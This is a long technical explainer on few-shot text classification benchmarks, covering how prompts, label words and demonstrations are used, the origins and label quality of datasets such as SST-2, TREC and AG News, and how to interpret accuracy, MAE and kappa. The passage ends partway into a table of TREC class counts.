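# Few-shot text classification benchmarks: the datasets, how to run them and what the scores show

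## What a few-shot classification test consists of

A few-shot text classification benchmark measures how well a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words) sorts texts into categories when given only a few labelled examples. "Few-shot" usually means between one and 32 labelled examples per category, where ordinary training would use thousands. Since about 2020, researchers have mostly used the same small group of English datasets. Some contain sentences from film reviews labelled by sentiment, and others contain news items labelled by topic or questions labelled by the kind of answer they call for. In natural-language inference datasets, each item is a pair of sentences labelled by whether the first (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither.

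The result is a single percentage. How much it shows about a model's grasp of language depends on what the labels record and how the model chose its answers.

### One review through the test

*Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) illustrates the task with the sentence "No reason to watch it." SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, has two labels, positive and negative, and the correct one here is negative.

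The tester first draws some labelled examples from the dataset's training set. Suppose the tester draws two, taken here from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021): "Subpar acting.", labelled negative, and "Beautiful film.", labelled positive. A labelled example that appears in the model's input is called a demonstration.

Next the tester needs a template, the fixed wording that goes around each text. Zhao and colleagues put "Input:" before the review and "Sentiment:" after it. The template turns classification into continuing a text, which language models already do. In the two demonstrations, the label follows "Sentiment:". For the review to be classified, "No reason to watch it.", the prompt stops at "Sentiment:" and the model has to supply the next word.

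Each class also needs a label word to represent it in the model's output, here "Positive" or "Negative". The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but the tester compares only the label words. Suppose "Negative" gets 0.30 and "Positive" gets 0.10, with the other 0.60 spread over unrelated words. Rescaled to add up to one, the two probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, so the prediction is negative, which is correct. For demonstrations D, text x and label word M(y) for class y, the prediction is the y with the highest P(M(y) | D, x). Under this rule the model cannot give an answer outside the label set, and it can be marked correct even if its most likely next word was not a label word.

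The tester then does the same for every item in the test set. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. Gao and colleagues scored SST-2 on 872 sentences, so an accuracy of 92.7% means about 808 right answers, and each sentence is worth 0.11 percentage points. Accuracy is usefully compared with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always answering with the most frequent class of the training set. This baseline is 50.9% on those 872 sentences but only 18.8% on TREC, a set of questions with six classes, so an accuracy of 50% would be worthless on SST-2 but respectable on TREC.

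A zero-shot test gives the model no demonstrations, only the text and usually an instruction or template. A K-shot test uses K labelled examples, but papers count K in two ways. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) count the demonstrations in total, typically 10 to 100, as many as fit into the input of their model GPT-3. Gao and colleagues count examples per class, so K = 16 means 32 labelled examples on SST-2 and 96 on TREC. The difference matters most when there are many classes, since a prompt with four demonstrations in total leaves at least two of TREC's six classes without any.

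### Two ways to use the examples

The procedure above is called in-context learning. The labelled examples go into the prompt, and the model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. Brown and colleagues made it the standard few-shot method with GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. It is convenient because a new prompt immediately gives a new classifier.

Prompt-based fine-tuning does change the weights. The tester rewrites the task as filling in a missing word and trains the model on the few labelled examples in that form. Gao and colleagues did this with RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model whose original training consisted of filling blanks in text. The review becomes "No reason to watch it. It was ___." and the label words are "great" and "terrible". If s(w) is the model's raw score for word w in the blank, then

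P(positive | x) = exp(s(great)) / [exp(s(great)) + exp(s(terrible))]

and training adjusts the weights to minimise −log P(correct class) over the labelled examples.

Standard fine-tuning attaches a new output layer, with random starting weights, instead of using the model's ability to predict words. For a two-class task on RoBERTa-large, that layer has 2,048 weights, which is a lot to learn from 32 examples. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no new weights. Gao and colleagues compared the two methods using 16 examples per class and averaged the results over five random draws. On SST-2, standard fine-tuning reached 81.4% accuracy and prompt-based fine-tuning reached 92.7%. On SNLI, an inference set, they reached 48.4% and 77.2%. Standard fine-tuning on the full training sets reached 95.0% on SST-2 and 92.6% on SNLI, so the prompt-based few-shot results were 2.3 and 15.4 points lower.

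Few-shot scores from in-context learning and fine-tuning are not interchangeable, so an accuracy figure means little without the method and the model. When Gao and colleagues left RoBERTa-large unchanged and put 32 demonstrations in its prompt, it scored 26.2% on TREC, below its zero-shot score of 32.0%. With prompt-based fine-tuning, the same model reached 84.8%. Gao and colleagues suspect that smaller models are not expressive enough for in-context learning. The two methods can also be combined, and adding demonstrations to the input during fine-tuning raised the SNLI score to 79.7%.

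### The usual datasets

Few-shot tests reuse datasets that were built for other purposes. The oldest came out of the question-answering competition at the TREC conference. *Learning Question Classifiers* (Li and Roth, 2002) sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, so that a system asked "What Canadian city has the largest population?" would need to consider only cities. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced a treebank to test whether models could combine the meanings of words, including negation, into the meaning of a sentence. The treebank supplies both SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment, and SST-2, which drops the neutral sentences and merges the rest into two classes. The usual versions of AG News and DBpedia come from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*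 (2015), by Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, who needed very large training sets and found most public ones too small. Their DBpedia set has 560,000 training texts, nearly all of which a few-shot test leaves unused.

Researchers then combined datasets into suites. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) brought nine existing tasks, including SST-2 and the inference sets MNLI and RTE, into one benchmark, *GLUE*, with a public leaderboard. They left out TREC because it was so close to solved that testing on it gave them little information. Within about a year, GLUE scores had passed those of non-expert humans, and Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) created a harder successor, *SuperGLUE*. Both teams described their suites as tests of general language understanding. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the field came to accept them as general markers of progress,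 not just collections of particular tasks.

Brown and colleagues then tested GPT-3 on SuperGLUE with demonstrations in the prompt. Within a year, Gao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues were also running few-shot tests on the older datasets, including TREC. RoBERTa-large scores 97.4% on TREC when trained on all 5,452 training questions, which supports the GLUE team's judgement that the dataset is easy. With standard fine-tuning on only 16 questions per class, it scores 88.8%, so TREC is harder when most of the training data is withheld.

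| Dataset | Task | Classes | Test items | Where the labels came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of a film-review sentence | 2 | 1,821 (development set: 872) | Crowd workers |
| SST-5 | Sentiment of a film-review sentence, graded | 5 | 2,210 | Crowd workers |
| AG News | Topic of a news item | 4 | 7,600 | Categories already attached to the articles |
| DBpedia | Type of thing a Wikipedia article describes | 14 | 70,000 | Classes in DBpedia, a community-built database drawn from Wikipedia |
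| TREC | Kind of answer a question calls for | 6 | 500 | Annotators, one label per question |
| SNLI | Inference between two sentences | 3 | 9,842 (development set) | Crowd workers |
| MNLI | Inference, premises from ten kinds of source | 3 | about 20,000 (development set: 9,815) | Crowd workers |
| RTE | Inference, entailment or not | 2 | about 3,000 (development set: 277) | Annual textual-entailment challenges |

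The test counts come from Socher and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Li and Roth, and the GLUE team, and the development-set counts come from Gao and colleagues. A development set is a labelled portion of a dataset that its makers set aside for tuning. Getting an official GLUE test score requires uploading predictions to the benchmark's website, and Gao and colleagues scored on the development sets instead. A few-shot accuracy on RTE may therefore be based on 277 sentence pairs, in which case each pair changes the accuracy by 0.36 percentage points.

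The suite is still in use. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) and *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (Song, Li and Xu, November 2026) both compare ways of choosing demonstrations on TREC, SST-2, SST-5, AG News and MNLI. Song, Li and Xu also ran recent models such as Qwen3.8-Flash on 500 items per dataset. With four demonstrations in total, chosen for their similarity to the text being classified, that model scored 96.0% on TREC, 96.0% on SST-2, 91.6% on AG News and 88.2% on MNLI, but only 56.4% on SST-5.

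### Where a high score can come from

A model that scores 96% after seeing four examples may have learned the task from them, but a high score can also come from knowledge the model already had or from quirks of the dataset. Often all three contribute, so the score alone doesn't show how much the model learned from the examples.

**Could the model already do the task?** The zero-shot score, measured without demonstrations, helps answer this. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3-8B, an openly available model from Meta, scored 94.7% on SST-2 with no demonstrations and 94.9% with one random demonstration per class. The examples helped far more on MNLI, where they raised the same model's score from 52.3% to 66.9%. Part of a model's prior knowledge is its semantic prior, meaning what it already associates with a label's name. For example, it associates "Positive" with praise without being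 shown. A less welcome form of prior knowledge is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's texts or labels in the training data. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for such overlap and found little effect on most datasets, though they flagged or withheld results on a few.

Even a clear gain from demonstrations does not show that the model learned anything new from them. In task recognition, the examples only show the model which of its existing abilities to apply and in what format to answer. In task learning, the model picks up from the examples a link between inputs and labels that it did not have. Brown and colleagues chose the term "few-shot" to be neutral between the two. A small experiment by Gao and colleagues shows how the two can be hard to separate. They replaced the label words "great" and "terrible" with "cat" and "dog", and prompt-based fine-tuning on 32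 film reviews still reached 91.5% on SST-2. The model must have learned to link "cat" with good films almost entirely from the examples, but it may already have been able to tell a good review from a bad one.

A classifier can sometimes predict a dataset's labels without the skill the dataset is meant to test. This happens when the way the dataset was made leaves patterns, called annotation artefacts, that give the labels away. One way to check an inference dataset for them is to train a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Inference can't be judged without the premise, so if the classifier beats chance, the wording of the hypotheses is giving away the labels. Because earlier studies had found artefacts in crowdsourced data, the GLUE team ran this check on a small diagnostic set that they had written by hand. They trained one classifier on SNLI hypotheses and another on MNLI hypotheses. These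 scored 32.7% and 36.4% on the diagnostic set, about what guessing among three classes would give.

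## Choosing a sentiment dataset

Few-shot tests of sentiment use at least eight English datasets. Each pairs a text with a label such as positive or negative, but the labels come from different sources. In some datasets, a reader judged the sentence itself. In others, the label is the star rating a reviewer gave to a whole film or restaurant, or simply the website the text came from. A high score means that the model reproduces these labels, so it is important to know how they were assigned.

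### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

SST-2 and SST-5 share their sentences with an older collection called MR, which is itself a common few-shot dataset. Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, built it from 10,662 snippets of critics' reviews, usually one sentence long, that they downloaded from Rotten Tomatoes. They labeled each snippet positive if the site rated the whole review "fresh" and negative if it rated the review "rotten".

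A review's overall verdict can be a poor label for a single sentence from it. In *Supplementary Material*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues give the example of a snippet that calls a film "empty and unsatisfying" but is labeled "fresh" because the full review gave the film three stars out of five. They therefore kept the sentences and replaced the labels. After removing 57 snippets in foreign languages, they ran a parser, a program that breaks a sentence into nested phrases. This produced 11,855 sentences containing 215,154 distinct phrases, from single words to whole sentences.

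Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then rated each phrase. Each task showed ten phrases picked at random, so workers judged fragments without the sentences around them. They used a slider from "very negative" to "very positive", with 25 positions and seven named ticks. The instructions warned that the task was "highly subjective".

Socher and colleagues don't report percentage agreement, but they give an average variance of 9.72 on the 25-point scale. If that is the variance among workers rating the same phrase, the standard deviation is about 3.1 positions, and neighbouring ticks are four positions apart. Workers who agreed on whether a phrase was positive or negative could therefore easily have chosen different ticks.

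The released dataset rescales the ratings to 0–1, averages them, and divides the scale into five equal bands: very negative, negative, neutral, positive and very positive. These class names don't match the slider's labels. The slider's "positive" tick is at 0.83, in the "very positive" band, and its "somewhat positive" tick is at 0.67, in the "positive" band. Socher and colleagues found that workers rarely used the ends of the slider, so the "very positive" class probably consists largely of sentences that workers rated only "positive". A model that relies on the literal class names will put some of these sentences one class too low, and a few demonstrations may not correct this.

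### One sentence under both label sets

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for sst* lists the sentence "Yet the act is still charming here." with a score of 0.722. Two workers choosing "somewhat positive" and one choosing "positive" would produce that average. The score falls between 0.6 and 0.8, so the SST-5 label is "positive". The SST-2 label is also "positive", because SST-2 merges the two upper bands. A model that predicts "very positive" for this sentence is therefore wrong on SST-5 but right on SST-2.

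The parse tree on the same page shows how rough the five-way labels are. The phrase "is still charming here" is labelled very positive, but the same phrase with its full stop is labelled positive. A full stop doesn't change the opinion, so the labels probably differ because different workers placed their sliders differently.

The same kind of accident also decides which sentences enter SST-2. The snippet "Light, cute and forgettable" has an average rating of 0.6, on the border between neutral and positive. If one worker moves the slider by one position, the average changes by 0.014, which is enough to determine whether SST-2 includes the sentence as positive or drops it. In MR, the sentence is labeled positive.

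### What SST-2 leaves out

SST-2 drops SST's neutral sentences, removing 1,624 of the 8,544 training sentences and 389 of the 2,210 test sentences. Most of these are lukewarm, mixed or merely descriptive, and a human reader would hesitate over them. Dropping them also loses some kinds of negation, which fit neither class. Socher and colleagues point out that calling a film "not terrible" makes it less bad than a terrible one without making it good.

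A good SST-2 score shows that a model can tell positive from negative opinions in film reviews when the opinion is clear. SST-2 doesn't test whether the model can recognize a sentence that expresses no opinion.

A high SST-2 score may not show much about grammar either, since a classifier can score above 80% and still miss most negations of positive sentences. A bag-of-words classifier uses the words in a text but not their order. Socher and colleagues used the full treebank to train a version that also uses pairs of neighbouring words, and it scored 83.1% on SST-2. They also negated 21 positive sentences, for example turning "I just loved every minute of this film" into a sentence about not liking a single minute. The classifier switched from positive to negative on only four.

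The test set contains so few difficult constructions that such a failure barely lowers overall accuracy. Only 131 test sentences have the form "X but Y" with different sentiment on the two sides. The word-pair classifier got 27% of them right, and the model that Socher and colleagues designed for combining meanings got 41%. A tester who wants evidence about composition should report results on these sentences separately, though with so few the results will be imprecise.

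The usual SST-2 release, which Hugging Face hosts, has 67,349 training items because it includes labelled phrases, whereas the original experiment had 6,920 training sentences. Demonstrations drawn at random from this release will often be fragments of a few words, while every test item is a full sentence. Some labels are also wrong. *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) cites error rates of around 2% for datasets such as SST and IMDb.

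### Scoring ordered labels

SST-5 keeps the neutral sentences, but accuracy is a crude measure for it. Potts (2020), one of the treebank's creators, calls the usual five-way scoring "particularly punishing" because it ignores the order of the classes. If the correct label is very positive, an answer of positive lowers the score as much as an answer of very negative.

Two other measures take distance into account. Number the classes from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive), and let g be the correct class and p the predicted one. Mean absolute error is the average distance between them:

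MAE = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|

Quadratic-weighted kappa squares the distances, so that large errors count for much more, and compares the total with what the same answers would give if someone shuffled them among the sentences at random:

κ = 1 − Σᵢ (pᵢ − gᵢ)² / [(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢ − gⱼ)²]

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement with the correct labels, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Suppose a test has five sentences, one from each class, and three models answer as follows.

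| Model | Answers for correct classes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Accuracy | MAE | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.86 |
| B | 4, 1, 2, 3, 0 | 60% | 1.6 | −0.60 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20% | 1.2 | 0.00 |

A and B have the same accuracy, although B calls the best film terrible and the worst one wonderful. A's squared errors add up to 2, and shuffling its predictions would give 14 on average, so its kappa is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. For B the sums are 32 and 20, so its kappa is −0.6. Model C never reads the text, but its mean absolute error is lower than B's because always predicting the middle rating limits the size of its errors. Reporting kappa or accuracy alongside the mean absolute error is safer than reporting the error alone.

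Potts objects to treating the five labels as a single ordered scale. On this view, negative, neutral and positive are separate classes, with the negative labels growing stronger in one direction and the positive labels in the other, and neutral is not a small amount of either. This is a fair point about sentiment in general, but it has less force for this dataset, because the workers gave their judgements on a single slider and the labels record positions along it. A three-way test with negative, neutral and positive is still a sensible compromise, since it keeps the neutral sentences that SST-2 discards and avoids the noisy border between "positive" and "very positive".

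### Labels from star ratings

The remaining datasets get their labels in other ways, and simple classifiers perform very differently on them. The word-list column gives the accuracy of a method that counts positive and negative words from a fixed list, with hand-written rules for negation. The last column gives the best result from a classifier that uses only words or short word sequences.

| Dataset | Source of the label | Largest class | Word list | Words or word sequences |
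|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Readers' ratings, neutral dropped | 52% | – | 83.1% |
| SST-5 | Readers' ratings | 27% | – | 41.9% |
| MR | Verdict on the whole review | 50% | 63.1% | 79.4% |
| IMDb | Reviewer's stars | 50% | – | 91.2% |
| Yelp, two classes | Reviewer's stars | 50% | – | 95.6% |
| Yelp, five classes | Reviewer's stars | 20% | – | 59.9% |
| CR | Opinions on product features | 64% | 74.3% | 81.8% |
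| MPQA | Polarity of a phrase | 69% | 81.8% | 86.7% |
| Subj | Website the sentence came from | 50% | – | 93.6% |

The SST rows come from Socher and colleagues, the Yelp rows from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest from Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and Bigrams*. The scores show how well a method can do on each dataset with little or no use of word order. They are not few-shot results, because the trained classifiers had thousands of labelled texts, and on Yelp more than half a million.

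The word list scores only 63.1% on MR, probably because critics often write indirectly. Wang and Manning mention a positive snippet that reads "not an inhumane monster". The bigger problem is that the label records the critic's view of the film, which the snippet may not express. No reader could recover every label from the text alone, so a score close to 100% would be a reason to suspect that the answers were in the model's training data.

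MR and SST-2 consist largely of the same sentences, so good results on both are not independent evidence that a method works. If demonstrations come from one dataset and the model is tested on the other, the demonstrations may include test sentences.

To test how well people can infer ratings from reviews, Pang and Lee compared pairs of reviews by the same critic with the ratings hidden. They judged whether the first review was more positive than the second, less positive or equally positive, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They were always right when the ratings differed by at least a star and a half, but their accuracy fell to 83% for a difference of one star and 69% for half a star. These numbers are rough because Pang and Lee were the only judges.

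Comparing reviews by one critic also avoids a problem in most datasets, that reviewers use stars differently. Rotten Tomatoes treats two and a half stars out of four as negative from some critics and possibly positive from others.

Text and label should match more often on IMDb than on MR, because the model sees the whole review and the person who wrote it chose the rating. *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas et al., 2011) introduced the dataset, which has 50,000 labelled film reviews whose writers also rated the film from one to ten. Reviews with ratings of four or less are labelled negative and those with seven or more positive, and the labelled data leaves out the ratings in between. The dataset includes no more than 30 reviews of any one film.

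The task is easy, however, because a review averages 231 words and has many chances to include a phrase that reveals its sentiment. A classifier that uses only single words and word pairs reaches 91.2% accuracy. The length also makes in-context learning awkward, since 16 demonstrations per class would take up about 7,400 words.

Yelp has two versions, both built from reviews of businesses. In the two-class version, Zhang and colleagues describe one and two stars as negative and three and four as positive. A three-star review therefore counts as positive on Yelp, while IMDb leaves out comparably middling reviews, so the "positive" label covers different opinions in the two datasets. A model that reads three stars as neutral loses points on Yelp for a reasonable judgement. A classifier based on short word sequences already scores 95.6%, so a better model can gain only a few points.

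The five-class version has the opposite problem, as the best of the many models that Zhang and colleagues trained on 650,000 reviews reached only 62.1% accuracy. The pilot study with critics suggests that much of the remaining error may come from the labels, because one customer may give three stars to a meal that another would give four. Mean absolute error and kappa suit this dataset for the same reason they suit SST-5.

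### Labels for product features and phrases

Minqing Hu and Bing Liu published CR, a set of sentences from customer reviews, in 2004 as part of their work on summarising opinions about products. The original labels identify the product features that a sentence comments on, such as a camera's battery, and whether each comment is favourable. The few-shot version has only one label per sentence, so a sentence that praises the zoom and complains about the battery has no correct label. CR is therefore best for testing whether a model recognises an opinion about one thing. It is a useful companion to SST-2 because its sentences are about products rather than films.

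MPQA items are much shorter, averaging three words. They are expressions of opinion taken from news articles. Annotators marked them with the article in view, but the model gets only the phrase. The word list does almost as well as trained classifiers, so a good MPQA score shows little more than that a model can distinguish favourable words from unfavourable ones. Wang and Manning suspected that the dataset separates methods poorly because its texts are so short.

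In CR, 64% of the examples are positive, and in MPQA, 69% are negative. Gao and colleagues nevertheless list 50.0% on both datasets as the score for always guessing the more common class. They tested on 2,000 randomly chosen items from each dataset, so their figure fits only if those samples had equal classes. Neither dataset has a standard test set, so the class balance may change from paper to paper, and testers should count the classes in their own sample. Neither Wang and Manning nor Gao and colleagues report how often annotators agreed, so anyone who wants an estimate of human accuracy on CR or MPQA has to look for it in the original annotation work or have people label a sample again.

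### Subj and the meaning of "subjective"

Subj is a dataset for classifying sentences as subjective or objective. In *A Sentimental Education*, Pang and Lee (2004) needed many labelled sentences, so they labelled them by source instead of by hand. There is therefore no annotator agreement to report. The subjective class is 5,000 review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, and the objective class is 5,000 sentences from plot summaries on the Internet Movie Database, which Pang and Lee described only as mostly objective.

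A classifier can do well on this dataset by telling plot summaries from review snippets, without detecting subjectivity. Plot summaries tell stories about characters, while review snippets are compressed and full of adjectives. Separating these two styles is enough to label nearly every example correctly, and simple word-based classifiers reach about 90% accuracy or more.

The few-shot results of Gao and colleagues fit this reading. With the label words "subjective" and "objective" and no examples, RoBERTa-large scored 51.4%, barely above chance. After fine-tuning on 16 examples per class, it scored about 91%, with or without a prompt that used those words. The meaning of the labels seems to have contributed almost nothing, though this small model may have handled the template badly. A simple check would be to have someone label 100 of the sentences using a written definition of subjectivity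 and see how often those labels match the website labels.

More recent work tests the label names directly on data that people annotated. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues, 2025) tests how well GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classifies news sentences from an evaluation contest. The paper reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's answers for a class that are right) with recall (the share of that class that the model finds).

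A detailed prompt scored 0.66 with the class names "subjective" and "objective", 0.72 with the neutral names "Category 1" and "Category 2", and 0.71 with a yes/no question. The neutral names raised precision on the subjective class from 46% to 69% but lowered recall from 56% to 47%. The model's ordinary sense of "subjective" may be broader than the annotators' definition, and neutral names may stop the model from relying on that broader sense.

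This result comes from one model tested on a few hundred English sentences. Six random demonstrations helped more than renaming the labels, raising the detailed prompt's score to 0.76. The comparison is easy to repeat on Subj. If a model does as well there with the label "Category 1" as with "subjective", it must be learning the boundary between the classes from the demonstrations.

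## Choosing a topic or question dataset

Topic datasets sort texts by subject, and question datasets sort questions by the kind of answer or help they call for. Their labels depend on people's choices, even though labelling a match report as sport seems more objective than giving a star rating. Someone chose a category for a news article, drew up an encyclopedia's list of types, or picked from a menu before posting a question.

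### Three topic datasets built the same way

Zhang and colleagues built each of AG News, DBpedia and Yahoo Answers by taking a large collection of texts that already had categories, keeping some of the categories and drawing the same number of texts from each category.

AG News comes from a web collection of 496,835 news articles from more than 2,000 sources. Zhang and colleagues kept the four largest categories (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech) and used only each article's title and short description, about 45 words on average. They do not say who assigned the categories or by what rules, so a tester has only the four names as a guide.

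This selection makes the task easier than sorting real news. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (Zhang and LeCun, 2015), an earlier version of the same work, lists 81,456 World articles and 41,194 Sci/Tech articles in the collection. The four categories together make up only about half of it, and the dataset leaves out the rest, so models are never tested on articles that fit none of the four classes. The dataset also gives every class equal weight, although World articles were about twice as common as Sci/Tech ones.

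The most obvious overlap in AG News is between Business and Sci/Tech, because technology firms are businesses. The invented headline "Chipmaker doubles profit on strong laptop sales" could be Business because of the profit or Sci/Tech because of the chips. Another, "Phone company launches cheaper handset", seems closer to Sci/Tech unless the description goes on to discuss the share price. AG News would give each article exactly one correct label, so a model that chose the other class would be marked wrong even where two editors could disagree. World and Business also overlap, for example when an attack on a pipeline raises the price of oil.

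Counting the errors for each pair of classes shows how much this matters. If most of them are between Business and Sci/Tech, the model probably understands the articles and just doesn't know how the dataset divides those two classes. Demonstrations that are close to the line between them may then help more than a stronger model would.

People wrote DBpedia's list of types by hand, based on the most common infoboxes, the summary panels beside Wikipedia articles. Zhang and colleagues chose fourteen types that do not overlap: company, educational institution, artist, athlete, office holder, means of transportation, building, natural place, village, animal, plant, album, film and written work. The model classifies each article from its title and short abstract.

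A DBpedia abstract normally opens with a definition, such as "X is a village in northern Poland", so the first sentence often contains the answer. The label names are more often the source of difficulty. "Office holder" is an unusual term for a politician, and some models favour certain label names whatever the text, as GPT-3 did on this dataset. A few articles also fit two classes. A footballer who became a minister is both an athlete and an office holder, and the label presumably depends on which infobox the editors used.

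Yahoo Answers was a website where users answered each other's questions. The person asking had to choose a category, which is the label. Zhang and colleagues took the ten largest main categories from an October 2007 copy of the site with 4,483,032 questions. The input is the question's title, body and best answer, about 112 words on average. The paper's text gives 5,000 test questions per class, but its table gives 60,000 in total, or 6,000 per class, as in the paper's earlier version.

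A question about whether it is rude to leave a wedding early could go under Society & Culture or Family & Relationships, and nobody checked that people with the same question chose the same category. Zhang and LeCun's neural network confused classes most for Society & Culture, Education & Reference, and Business & Finance. These categories are so broad that a question about paying for a college course could fit any of them.

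### How far single words go

Zhang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the full training sets. One used the counts of the 50,000 most frequent words, ignoring their order. Another used the counts of the 500,000 most frequent sequences of one to five words. The table gives the better result from two ways of weighting the counts. Next to it is the best result from a neural network that reads words in order, taken from *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2016).

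| Dataset | Classes | Always the same class | Single words | Word sequences | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 25.0% | 89.6% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 7.1% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 10.0% | 71.0% | 68.5% | 75.2% |

With a vocabulary of only 5,000 words, Zhang and LeCun's classifier still reached 86.7% on AG News and 96.2% on DBpedia.

These classifiers learned from between 120,000 and 1.4 million labelled texts, so a language model that gets 90% on AG News from a handful of examples saves a great deal of labelling. That score doesn't show much reading skill, because a model can reach it by knowing which words go with which subject. Song, Li and Xu measured 91.6% for Qwen3.8-Flash with four demonstrations, slightly below the 2015 result for counting word sequences. Since a strong model does no better than a word counter here, the labels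 probably limit the score.

A more recent experiment suggests the same. *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (Pantelidis, Randl and Henriksson, 2025) tested two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with two demonstrations per class. The demonstrations were chosen at random, by the words they shared with the text being classified, or by similarity of meaning as measured by a separate model. On AG News and DBpedia, matching on shared words worked about as well as matching on meaning. On Yahoo Answers, the version with 70 billion weights did clearly better than the one with 8 billion, so this dataset separates models that the other two may not.

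Accuracy on Yahoo Answers has a low ceiling, however. Zhang and LeCun's large network reached 99.4% on the AG News training texts, having more or less memorised them, but only 73.4% on the Yahoo Answers training questions. They suggest that some of the classes are inherently hard to tell apart. The Yahoo Answers training set is also more than ten times larger than AG News's and so harder to memorise, but size is unlikely to be the whole reason, because their network reached 99.96% on DBpedia's 560,000 training texts. A few-shot score of 70% on Yahoo Answers may therefore be close to the best anyone can expect, while a score of 90% on DBpedia would be lower than that of a simple classifier based on word counts.

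### Questions sorted by their answers

Li and Roth defined fifty fine classes of question, such as city, date, animal and definition, to tell a question-answering system what kind of answer to look for. They grouped these into six coarse classes: abbreviation, entity, description, human, location and numeric value. The usual few-shot version uses the coarse classes.

The examples below come from Hugging Face's *TREC QC* and another copy of the dataset on Hugging Face. The last column gives the part of each question that determines its class.

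| Question | Class | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the first pyramid? | Human | "who" |
| How many islands make up Antigua? | Numeric value | "how many" |
| How do you make a million bucks? | Description | "how do", a request for a method |
| What is deconstructionism? | Description | "what is" and a single term |
| What is the habitat of the chickadee? | Location | "habitat" |
| What is Li'l Abner's last name? | Human | a person's "name" |
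| What is the softest part of the body? | Entity | "part of the body" |
| What does the abbreviation AIDS stand for? | Abbreviation | "stand for" |

A model can classify a question by answer type without being able to answer it. For example, it can predict that the answer to "Who built the first pyramid?" is a person even if it can't name the builder.

The question word alone is enough to classify a minority of questions. *Question Classification using Head Words and their Hypernyms* (Huang, Thint and Qin, 2008) counts the question words in the 500 test questions: 349 begin with or contain "what", 47 "who", 34 "how", 27 "where", 26 "when", 11 "which" and 4 "why", with 2 left over. The paper's classifier used only the question word for "when", "where" and "why" questions, and got all 57 right. For "how" questions it also used the next word, which separates "how many" from "how do", and got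 all 34 right.

These counts allow a rough estimate of how a rule based only on the question word would score on TREC. The rule predicts human for "who", location for "where", numeric value for "when" and "how", and description for "why" and "what". It gets nearly all of the "who", "where", "when", "how" and "why" questions right, about 136 in total. About six of the 138 description questions in the test set begin with "why" or "how", so the rule also gets about 132 "what" questions right. The total is about 268 out of 500, or 54%, so a few-shot model with that score may have learned no more than this rule.

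The remaining errors are mostly on "what" questions. When Huang and colleagues added the head word, the one word that names what the question asks for (such as "habitat"), accuracy rose to 92.0%. With further features the same classifier reached 93.4%, and all 33 of its errors were on "what" questions. For the fifty fine classes, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2008) trained a classifier on single words in *Classifying What-type Questions by Head Noun Tagging*, and 86 of its 95 errors were on questions with "what", "which", "name" or "list".

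Sentence patterns provide much of the information needed to classify TREC questions. According to *Multi-class Hierarchical Question Classification for Multiple Choice Science Exams* (2019), the best result on the fifty classes, 97.2%, came from rules that exploit the regular syntax of short factual questions. The paper's own classifier, which fine-tunes the language model BERT, reached 92.0%. A high TREC score is good evidence that a model can map a question's form and main noun to a type of answer, but little evidence of how well it reads longer or less regular text.

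### Where the TREC labels are arbitrary

Li and Roth acknowledge that some questions fit more than one class. "What is bipolar disorder?" could call for a definition or the name of a disease, and "What is the PH scale?" could call for a definition or a number. Both remain ambiguous in the six-class version because their possible labels belong to different coarse classes. "What do bats eat?" could go under food, plant or animal, but it is not ambiguous in the six-class version because all three belong to entity.

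The annotators nevertheless gave every question exactly one label, picking the class that seemed most suitable. Li and Roth's own classifier could name several classes when it was unsure. Its first choice matched the annotators' label on 91.0% of the test questions, and its full list, which averaged 1.54 classes, included their label on 98.8%. Although extra guesses always help, such a large rise from about half a guess more per question suggests that many of the errors were close calls.

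Other labels are inconsistent. Huang and colleagues found that questions about the populations of Kansas and Arcadia, Florida, have different fine labels, "other" and "count". Both questions have the same coarse label, numeric value, so the inconsistency doesn't appear in the coarse version. But the coarse label for "Where do chihuahuas come from?" is "description" in Hugging Face's copy, although a place would answer it.

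Some of TREC's labelling conventions are consistent but unexpected. For example, companies count as human because the human class includes groups and organisations. A model that relies on the ordinary meaning of "human" will get such questions wrong until a demonstration shows it the rule. This is one of the few places in TREC where examples can teach something the label names do not convey. A separate test with altered labels is needed to determine whether a given model needs the examples or recognises the task from the label names alone.

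### Class counts and the 18.8% baseline

Unlike the topic datasets, TREC has classes of very different sizes, and their proportions differ between the training and test data. The test counts below come from Li and Roth, and the training counts come from the released file of 5,452 questions.

| Class | Training questions | Share | Test questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
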